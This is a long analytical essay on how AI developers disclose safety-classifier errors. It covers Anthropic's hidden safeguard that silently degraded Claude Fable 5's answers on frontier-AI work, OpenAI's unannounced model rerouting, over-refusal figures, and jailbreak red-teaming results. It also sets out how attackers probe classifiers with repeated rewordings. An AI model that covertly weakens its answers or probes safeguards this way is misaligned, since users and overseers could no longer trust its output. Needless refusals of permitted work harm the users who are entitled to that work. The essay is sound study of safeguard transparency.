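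Keeping details of a classifier secret helps most when bans are hard to evade, attackers work alone, each response reveals little, and the provider changes its defences faster than attackers can work them out. It helps very little when attackers could learn those details from a few requests.

### When secrecy misleads honest users

Keeping the rules secret can also make a classifier less accurate, because honest people don't know how to avoid being rejected. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using the example of bank loan decisions.

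Applicants want a loan whether or not they will repay it, and they can change some of the facts the bank considers, for instance by taking out extra credit cards. A bank that expects this will set a stricter standard. Reliable applicants know what they must do to meet it if the bank publishes its rule. Otherwise, they have to guess the rule from the decisions their friends received, and some will guess wrong and be denied a loan they deserved.

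Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. Let f be the bank's real rule and f̂ the applicants' guess at it. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first term is the bank's error rate when applicants adapt to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they adapt to the real rule. If the bank misjudges 25% of applicants with a secret rule and 16% with a public one, the price is 9 percentage points. A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

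The team proved that secrecy must increase the bank's error rate if it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under a public rule. In their model, everyone whose decision changes would have got the loan under the public rule and is refused under the secret one. Suppose the bank's error rate with a public rule is 4% and secrecy changes the decision for 10% of applicants. At most 4% of all applicants can be people whom the public rule would have wrongly approved. At least 6% therefore deserved the loan but were refused, so secrecy causes more errors than it prevents.

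The team simulated applicants' behaviour with 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper to estimate how much accuracy is lost when the decision rule is secret. The loss was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In a simpler artificial test, the loss stayed near 30 points even after applicants had learned the rule almost perfectly, because many of them aimed just above where they thought the cutoff was and fell slightly short. The team also found cases in which secrecy made the decisions more accurate.

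These results apply only partly to safety classifiers. A chemist who doesn't know the rules may phrase a harmless question badly and get blocked, just like the reliable borrower. But when a would-be poisoner guesses wrong and gets blocked, secrecy has worked as intended. The price of opacity gives both outcomes equal weight. If secrecy led to 500 wrongly blocked chemists and five correctly blocked poisoners among a million users, the price would be 495 per million. Because that is positive, the bank's reasoning would favour publishing the rules. But if letting one poisoner through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking one chemist, secrecy is the better choice, because stopping five poisoners then outweighs wrongly blocking up to 5,000 chemists, and secrecy blocks only 500.

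The case for secrecy is stronger for some subjects than others, so a provider could reasonably publish detailed rules for insults and keep some of its rules on nerve agents private. The case also depends on whether attackers are worse than chemists at guessing the rules. A determined attacker may study the classifier for weeks, whereas a chemist will probably give up after the second refusal. If secrecy mostly confuses people who give up easily, it will stop few attacks and produce many false alarms.

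### The legal debate about gaming

Legal scholars have discussed the same trade-off for algorithms that select people for tax audits, parole or airport searches. They call it "gaming" when people change their behaviour to get a better decision than they deserve. In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a repeated cycle in which people adapt to an algorithm and its owner then corrects it. They argue that gaming can have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy, and that the law sometimes protects it and sometimes suppresses it without a clear policy. On this view, a provider cannot settle the question of disclosure just by showing that some people would adapt.

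Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, are more sceptical of secrecy. They argue that harmful gaming is possible only under fairly narrow conditions. The algorithm must rely on loose proxies, which are facts only weakly connected to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change those facts. A prisoner who learns that a parole algorithm counts earlier arrests, for example, cannot undo them. People must also understand how the algorithm combines the facts, which is hard when it uses many at once.

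Safety classifiers meet the first two conditions better than most of the algorithms that Cofone and Strandburg had in mind. The wording of a request is a loose proxy for what someone will do with the answer, and the user can easily rewrite it. But a request that changes too much no longer gets a harmful answer, which is probably why most of the attackers' prompts in Anthropic's 2025 contest failed even against a model without safeguards. The third condition gives less protection than it seems to. A classifier's complexity stops someone from planning an attack based on a published description, but an attacker who can try many requests doesn't need to understand why one of them works.

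Cofone and Strandburg's most useful point for providers is that disclosure can be partial. They recommend that decision-makers generally disclose what an algorithm is designed to predict, because people cannot alter that choice but can debate whether it is a good one. For a safety classifier, that would mean disclosing its definition of harm, including any safety margin. The two also distinguish harmful gaming from adaptations that benefit everyone. Suppose a nurse learns that a classifier tends to block vague questions about overdoses, and so asks a more precise one. She has changed her behaviour to get past a block, but the classifier also makes one fewer mistake.

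The discussion site Reddit has tried partial disclosure. According to Christian Sandvig and colleagues, it published most of its code but kept secret the part that disguises vote counts, because spammers could have used it to manipulate the rankings.

### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

The best argument for secrecy concerns the most dangerous attackers. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who wrote in 2006 that most criminals are "not too bright" but the most dangerous terrorists are clever and motivated and will use whatever information they have. They also quote an affidavit in which an FBI official argued that discussing the abilities of phone-tracking devices in court would help suspects develop countermeasures.

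The argument for secrecy is that a provider should keep a fact about its classifier private if it is unsure how much the fact would help an attacker. The public loses only some information if the provider is too cautious, whereas a mistaken disclosure could lead to deaths. One successful request about a biological weapon might do more damage than all the false alarms in a year, and a provider cannot take back a published fact. Disclosures that are harmless alone might help an attacker when combined, for instance if one document names a weak category and another gives the exact rules for it. Even a secret that only delays an attacker gives the provider time to notice the probing and fix the gap.

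Attackers who are clever and patient enough to exploit a table of error rates are also the most able to find gaps themselves. AISI often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, though with privileged access that criminals lack. Secrecy works better against unskilled attackers. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow a script and get stuck when one step fails. This supports withholding working examples, which such attackers could use as scripts, but it does little to justify hiding a miss rate.

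Secrecy may also deprive the public of better protection. If nobody outside a company knows that its classifier misses a fifth of harmful requests, nobody can press the company to improve it, and customers won't add protections of their own. Swire warns that organisations without strong competition tend to hide more than is good for society. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that decision-makers can respond to the threat of gaming either with secrecy or by building an algorithm that is harder to game. Secrecy is often cheaper for them, even when the stronger algorithm would be better for the public.

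Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone suspected people of sometimes using the argument that disclosure enables gaming to avoid a debate about trade secrets or about how explainable an algorithm really is. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a later article, proposes a disclosure test based on the pattern of an algorithm's errors. If the algorithm treats social groups very differently, or makes far more errors of one kind than the other, the law should presume in favour of further disclosure unless the decision-maker can justify its secrecy.

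This test would need adjusting for safety classifiers, because when harm is rare, even a well-designed classifier will produce many more false positives than false negatives, and a provider may choose this imbalance to prevent a catastrophe. The comparison between groups is easier to apply. If a classifier blocked harmless questions in Ukrainian ten times as often as the same questions in English, publishing this would help Ukrainian speakers and give an attacker very little, since the figure covers only harmless questions.

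The risk of catastrophic harm is a convincing reason to withhold live scores, methods of detecting suspicious accounts, and working examples that the provider hasn't fixed. It is a weak reason to withhold miss rates and false-positive rates across a broad field such as biology, which measure how well a safeguard works without revealing where it fails. The remaining disagreement is therefore over narrow categories and detailed rules. Whether to disclose these depends on how many probes disclosure would save an attacker and how easily a banned attacker can come back. A provider is well placed to estimate both, and could publish its reasoning even when it withholds the figures.

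## Whether users are told that a classifier has acted

A provider also reveals something about its classifier whenever it tells a user that a request was flagged. Attackers can use these notices to learn which wordings get caught, but honest users need them to understand why an answer is missing or worse than usual. When a classifier flags a request, the provider has five main options.

| Provider's response | What an honest user learns | What someone benchmarking the model learns | What an attacker learns |
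|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | That a safeguard stopped the request, and sometimes why | How many questions the model refused | That this wording failed |
| Announced fallback | That a weaker model answered | Which answers came from the weaker model | That this wording failed, though the weaker model may still help |
| Unannounced fallback | Nothing, unless the speed or style changes | A score that mixes two models | Little, unless a log names the model |
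| Deliberately weaker answer | Nothing | A score that is too low, with no sign of the cause | Little, unless they can check the answer's quality |
| Logging alone | Nothing, but the answer is the normal one | The model's real score | Nothing until the provider acts on the log |

When a classifier only logs a flagged exchange, an attacker still gets the full answer, so logging alone suits cases where the provider can prevent the harm later, for instance by closing an account.

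A deliberately weakened answer can harm an honest user more than a refusal. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system why her language model's training runs keep failing. If it refuses, she can ask a colleague or try another system, but if it gives a poor answer that looks like its best effort, she may spend a week on the wrong fix.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and that users would be told each time.

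The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered the development of frontier language models, including the design of AI chips and of the systems used to train large models. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison copied it onto his blog. According to the text in Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, and Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as:

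- changing the user's prompt,
- using steering vectors, which shift the numbers inside the model as it works,
- fine-tuning a small part of the model or a small addition to it.

Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it on national security grounds, saying that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve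 their chips.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the revision on 11 June. This is good practice, but the new text omits the original estimate of how much traffic the safeguard would affect. Willison's copy gives the estimate as about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports 0.03%, so the 0.05% in Noqta (2026) seems to be a mistake.

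Even the correct figure gives little idea of the effect on the people concerned. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic, and each used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened the model's responses to about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%. The estimate also covers every request the safeguard would affect, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate.

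Some press reports confuse this safeguard with the others. Rerouting was part of the remedy, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspected distillation requests would now fall back visibly, though Anthropic had announced those fallbacks at launch. The distinction matters for measuring the effect, because anyone can test Opus 4.8, which is a separate product, but outsiders had no way to test the weakened Fable 5 separately.

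### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic explained its reasoning in a statement to developers on 11 June, most of which Willison reproduces. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote, and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose a hypothetical narrow classifier misses one in ten rewordings of a prohibited request. If users see a notice whenever it fires, an attacker who tries 20 independent rewordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, and the absence of a notice shows which one. To reduce that chance to 18%, the provider has to cut the miss rate to one in a hundred. The quickest way is to block a wide range of similar requests, many of them harmless. If the safeguard were hidden, the attacker would still get about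 two full-strength answers out of 20, but would have to work out which ones they were.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives a real example of a margin that was too wide. On 10 June, its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the visible safeguards passed the question to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering it normally.

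Anthropic's argument is weaker when attackers can easily judge the quality of an answer. Engineers at a rival company can run the code they receive, time it, and give the same task to another model. This takes more work than reading a notice, so hiding the safeguard would have slowed them somewhat. But Anthropic had already disclosed in the system card that the safeguard existed and which subjects it covered, so a careful rival knew what to check. A student with no other model for comparison would have been much easier to fool.

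Users can also notice a hidden safeguard if it works badly. In the revised card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. It says the launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim of very few false positives. Users couldn't report wrongful blocks, because they didn't know about them. Anthropic could have reviewed flagged requests, but without users' knowledge of their own work.

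Any increase in false positives from making the safeguard visible may have been small or temporary. Anthropic warned in June that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers, but by September it was measuring few in this category. This is weak evidence, since the number may be low only because few people make such requests, and Anthropic has published no false-positive rate for either version.

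### Trust, benchmarks and research

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cyber and biology filters, even though they were frustrating. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to making a model less intelligent without telling the user, which he called "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research. He later praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

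If Anthropic's estimate was right, nearly all of Fable 5's bad answers were ordinary mistakes. But someone working on language models could not have told an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one, so they had good reason to distrust all the answers on that subject. Lambert also worried that the practice might lead to, for example, a model that secretly manipulates a workplace because it classifies the work as unsafe.

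Critics also worried that academic researchers would be unable to benchmark the model. Anthropic's own tests show how much it would help researchers to be told when a classifier has acted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Anthropic could explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it knew that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. It published no Fable 5 score for another test, ProgramBench, because the cyber classifiers block that test's main task.

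Vals AI could score Fable 5 both with and without Opus 4.8's help only because it could see the refusals. An outside tester could not make that comparison if the weakening were hidden. Although the weakening would have affected only a small share of traffic, it could still have distorted a benchmark, since a test of AI research might consist almost entirely of requests for which Anthropic meant to weaken the answers.

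Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which notifying users would not address. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the restriction would hinder people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai argued that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

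Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, instead treats limits on rivals as legitimate and the secrecy as the serious mistake.

Secretly weakening answers is hard to justify, whichever view of the restriction is right. Anthropic could have released Fable 5 with a broad, visible fallback and narrowed it later, as it did in biology. It could also have kept its methods of detecting suspicious accounts secret without deliberately giving anyone a bad answer.

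### What developers receive now

Anthropic used to tell developers much less. In older guidance, which applied from the Claude 4 models onwards, it said that a classifier's refusal came with no additional message and that developers had to write their own for users.

The programming interface now usually adds a short explanation to a refusal, along with one of five categories:

| Category | Subject |
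|---|---|
| cyber | Cyberattacks, such as writing malware |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy |

Anthropic leaves the category empty when a refusal fits none of these. The refusal details don't include the passage that triggered the classifier or the classifier's score. The score would be more useful to an attacker than the passage.

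If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response also includes the name of the model that answered. A marker shows where one model's output ends and the next one's begins, and gives the category of the refusal. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses still include the correct model name, but they have no marker because no model refused that request. A developer who looks only for markers will therefore undercount the weaker model's answers.

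Developers can also miss refusals if they monitor only for errors, because the interface reports a refusal as a successful response. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallbacks separately.

In these notices, Anthropic tells the developer exactly what happened, and the developer decides what to pass on. Someone using another company's app built on Claude may therefore see nothing. In Anthropic's own apps, users see which model answered.

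### Rerouting at OpenAI

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that sent messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model without announcing the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying subscribers complained of "secret safety routers" and could not turn the routing off.

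OpenAI's purpose was different from Anthropic's. It wanted a model that would handle such conversations with more care, so the replacement was not necessarily worse for the user. But users who had chosen a particular model still had an interest in knowing that another had replied. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a user on OpenAI's forum later quoted the company's description of a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under rerouted replies.

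A similar problem arose in February 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had become slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company may reroute requests this way when its automated systems detect possible cybersecurity risks, and that these systems can mistake ordinary work for a risk.

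OpenAI planned to add notices throughout Codex, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By April, users could see the rerouting in a notice within the product and in the model name in the response logs (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user resolved the flags through its verification programme or the restriction ended. A notice is especially valuable to an honest programmer in that position, because rewording a single request would not restore access to the better model.

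## How AI developers describe gaps in frontier models' safeguards

A notice covers only one flagged request, so anyone who wants to know beforehand where a classifier tends to go wrong has to rely on the developer's system cards and announcements. Developers mention many errors in these documents, but how much detail they give varies widely. The table shows four levels of detail, with invented examples for a classifier that guards against chemical weapons.

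| Level of detail | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | The classifier sometimes blocks harmless questions | The classifier sometimes misses harmful requests |
| Named category | It often blocks questions about pesticides | It misses more in long conversations |
| Measured rate | It blocks 6% of harmless questions about pesticides | It misses 12% of harmful requests in long conversations |
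| Reproducible detail | A list of blocked questions, with the date and settings | A working jailbreak |

It is usually safe to publish enough detail for readers to reproduce a false alarm. For example, a journalist reported that Fable 5 would not answer "What is protein?", which readers could try themselves. The same detail about a harmful request that the classifier missed would give readers a working attack, so it is unreasonable to expect a developer to publish it before fixing the gap. More detail is also not always more useful. A pesticide chemist learns more from the category named in the table than from an exact error rate averaged over all users.

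### What Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests". In July, it published a much more specific statement that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The last column of the table follows from Anthropic's stated intentions.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends | What would count as an error |
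|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything | Any answer |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until it can limit access to people it trusts | Any answer |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" | Unclear |
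| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow | Any block |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. Security staff regularly practise evading detection, for example. Anthropic prohibits such activities anyway because they could do great harm and are common in real attacks. For high-risk dual use, it says that legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The text of a request seldom shows either, so a better classifier would not remove the problem. This is a good reason to block the whole category for ordinary users and open it to verified ones.

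The description of low-risk dual use is the least helpful part of the statement. Anthropic says it allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction, which would be true whether it blocked 30% or 70% of them. Users who do this kind of work can't tell whether a block is a mistake. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate for the category either, because Anthropic treats neither allowing nor blocking a request as an error.

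Anthropic also lists subjects that its cyber classifiers do not cover:

- fraud and scams that involve no malware,
- cheating in computer games,
- solving captchas and collecting data from websites automatically,
- general financial crime, including the theft of cryptocurrency.

Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. The list is useful to researchers looking for gaps. For instance, it shows that someone who gets Fable 5 to help with a game cheat, or to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model and publishes), has not found a failure of the cyber classifiers.

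The statement treats finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can, so the boundary moves as other models improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing. Suppose that in July only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, and its classifiers fail to block one in ten requests for help with it. Those answers count as misses. If a rival releases a model in October that finds the same flaws, the same answers become acceptable, and the miss rate falls although the classifier works exactly as before. The rule is sensible, since blocking Fable 5 would then protect nobody, but any miss rate for this category would need a date and a list of the models Anthropic used for comparison.

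In its July statement, Anthropic names categories of false alarms unusually well but gives only a general warning about misses. It explains why it blocks some harmless requests on purpose, but not why it gives no figure for how many. It also warns that the examples describe what it currently intends and that the classifiers may change.

### What changed in biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that had reduced fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. It said users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and that Fable 5 could help doctors and nurses more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

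Anthropic's explanation for blocking so much is fairly persuasive. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison. Anthropic also argued that without a very broad classifier, it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months, including from people with no interest in biology.

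The announcement does not include a false-negative rate for either the old or the new classifier. Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could reduce false alarms without increasing misses. But a provider can also reduce false alarms just by raising the threshold. In the invented list of ten messages used earlier, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces false alarms from three to one. The provider could truthfully announce "67% fewer false positives", even though the classifier would now miss one harmful message in four instead of none. Anthropic did more than change a threshold, but without miss rates readers can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from flagging less.

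An overall miss rate for biology would help an attacker very little, for the reasons given earlier. Anthropic could have published one or explained why it preferred not to.

### Two percentages with several meanings

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it described it as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". These are different quantities, because the first also counts requests from virologists and drug developers, which still fall back. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a third version, that medical or biology questions will have 85% fewer interventions.

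Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on professional research. If only the elementary fallbacks fell, by 85%, the total would drop to 235, a fall of 76.5%. If instead the total fell by 85% and the professional fallbacks stayed the same, elementary fallbacks would drop to 50, a fall of 94%. The difference hardly matters to students, who benefit either way, but a pharmaceutical company that read the Axios version could reasonably expect an improvement that Anthropic never promised.

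The cybersecurity figure for Fable 5.1 has a similar problem. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in one part of the announcement, but in another it tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages would normally differ.

| Invented example | False alarms | Correct blocks | All interventions |
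|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 60% fewer false alarms, correct blocks unchanged | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 60% fewer interventions, correct blocks unchanged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60% fewer of both | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Anthropic's two figures can both be right if there were hardly any correct blocks to begin with, or if correct blocks also fell by about 60%. Correct blocks could well have fallen that much without any loss of accuracy, because Anthropic no longer treats requests to find vulnerabilities as violations. But a classifier that had become worse at catching attacks would produce the same numbers. Anthropic still sends requests to its Opus models if they involve penetration testing, writing exploits or scanning compiled programs for flaws.

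Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining interventions reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic says that interventions probably lowered Fable 5.1's results.

Customer complaints may explain why Anthropic publishes improvements in its classifiers' false alarms but not in their misses. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions. Customers may switch to a competitor when a classifier interrupts their work, but they are unlikely to leave because it missed someone else's harmful request.

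### OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives recall for the system that monitors conversations about biology and cybersecurity, but no precision or false-positive rate. A fast classifier first flags messages about either subject, and a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policy then determines whether to block the answer.

In addition to overall recall, OpenAI reports recall separately for users' prompts and the model's answers. The test examples were a mix of real traffic and artificial examples. The last column below shows what we calculate overall recall would be if the two checks made independent errors and a catch by either one counted.

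| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall | Overall if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI does not define "overall" precisely. If it counts a catch by either check on the same conversations, checking prompts as well as answers would raise recall by only 0.8 percentage points in cybersecurity, compared with about five in biology, because the two cyber checks would be missing almost exactly the same things. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the separate figures, because the overall ones alone would have hidden this overlap.

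OpenAI gives only a general warning about false alarms, saying that its measures "can create friction for benign users". It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Most of the additional blocks may be harmless requests. For example, if the old safeguards caught half of all harmful requests, the new ones could catch at most twice as many. Blocking ten times as much of the same traffic would then mean that at least 80% of the blocked requests were not harmful. OpenAI probably counts a lot of dual-use work as "potentially harmful" and now blocks it on purpose, so the increase may be intended. Legitimate security researchers still needed to know how many of the additional blocks would affect them.

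The card also contains an early result for a more dangerous kind of misuse, in which AI helps an expert create a new biological threat. OpenAI wrote six test tasks for this, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used in attempting them. OpenAI does not describe the underlying scenarios because they might give someone dangerous ideas, but it showed them to selected outside experts. This is a good way to withhold information because readers still learn what kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen it.

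OpenAI also reports weaknesses in the main model. Without classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts in OpenAI's test, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. GPT-5.6 Sol needlessly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5.

### A jailbreak before and after the fix

OpenAI also used automated red-teaming, in which programs search for jailbreaks, on GPT-5.6. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a type of AI chip. OpenAI then tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take the model hundreds of steps.

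| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards blocking | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards blocking | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so a low success rate can't be explained by the model becoming too confused to do the work, as happens with some jailbreaks. The original safeguards therefore prevented about 88% of the successes the attacker would otherwise have had, and the improved ones prevented all of them.

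This is the best description of a single miss in any of these documents. OpenAI names the field, gives the rates before and after the repair, and includes the baseline needed to interpret them. It does not describe the jailbreak itself, in keeping with its policy of withholding details that attackers might use.

The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI found others in every round of its own tests. OpenAI promised to keep searching for jailbreaks automatically after launch, to reproduce and fix reported ones, to test again afterwards, and to run further tests with AISI, but it did not promise to publish the results.

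### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like OpenAI's other jailbreak tests, this one leaves out the classifiers. According to the system card, OpenAI built the prompts with programs instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on a test designed around the older models' weaknesses.

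OpenAI gives fewer numbers for the jailbreaks it found in Astra than it did for GPT-5.6. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and says it added fixes. It reports that attacks from earlier rounds no longer produced a working exploit that met its criteria, but it does not say how many jailbreaks it found or how often they succeeded before and after the fixes.

Four private organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the work. These criteria are sensible for finding the most dangerous attacks, but they could exclude a jailbreak that unlocked prohibited answers of somewhat lower quality.

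The most useful figures in the Astra card come from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested whether the model and its safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

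SecureBio measured both kinds of error and found that misses fell by about half while false alarms rose almost fivefold. Whether that is an overall improvement depends on how harmful the missed requests were, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that answers it counted as non-refusals varied a lot in risk. Its figures also combine the effects of the classifiers and the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of the model alone, unsafe answers to the most serious biology prompts also fell, from 5.7% to 0.2%, and needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, so better training of the model probably explains part of SecureBio's result.

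OpenAI also measured how much useful security work its safeguards deliberately block. It compared Astra's standard safeguards with those of Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defenders. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue's. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These figures are much more informative to an unverified security professional than Anthropic's "large fraction", because they suggest that Astra will be practically useless for writing such exploits.

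In its pre-release announcement, OpenAI warned that extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some of those checks belong to a separate monitor that looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI says in the card that the monitor may miss such behaviour or react only after the harm has occurred. It also names one programming interface where the monitor does not run and gives the technical reason.

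### What each document leaves out

The table places the documents on the scale separately for each kind of error. A relative change, such as "85% fewer", ranks between a named category and a measured rate because readers learn that the error was measured but not how often it occurs.

| Document | False alarms | Misses | Main omission | Reason given for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber statement, July | Named categories | General warning | Share of requests blocked in each category | None |
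| Anthropic's biology update, August | Relative change, with named categories | General warning | Miss rate | None |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 announcement, September | Relative change, with named categories | No critical jailbreak found | Miss rate | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, July | General warning for the classifiers | Measured rates | Precision | None |
| | | | Details of attacks and defences | Could help attackers |
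| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, September | Measured rates for biology and some security work | Measured rates for biology | Number and success rates of new jailbreaks | Could help attackers, as a general reason |

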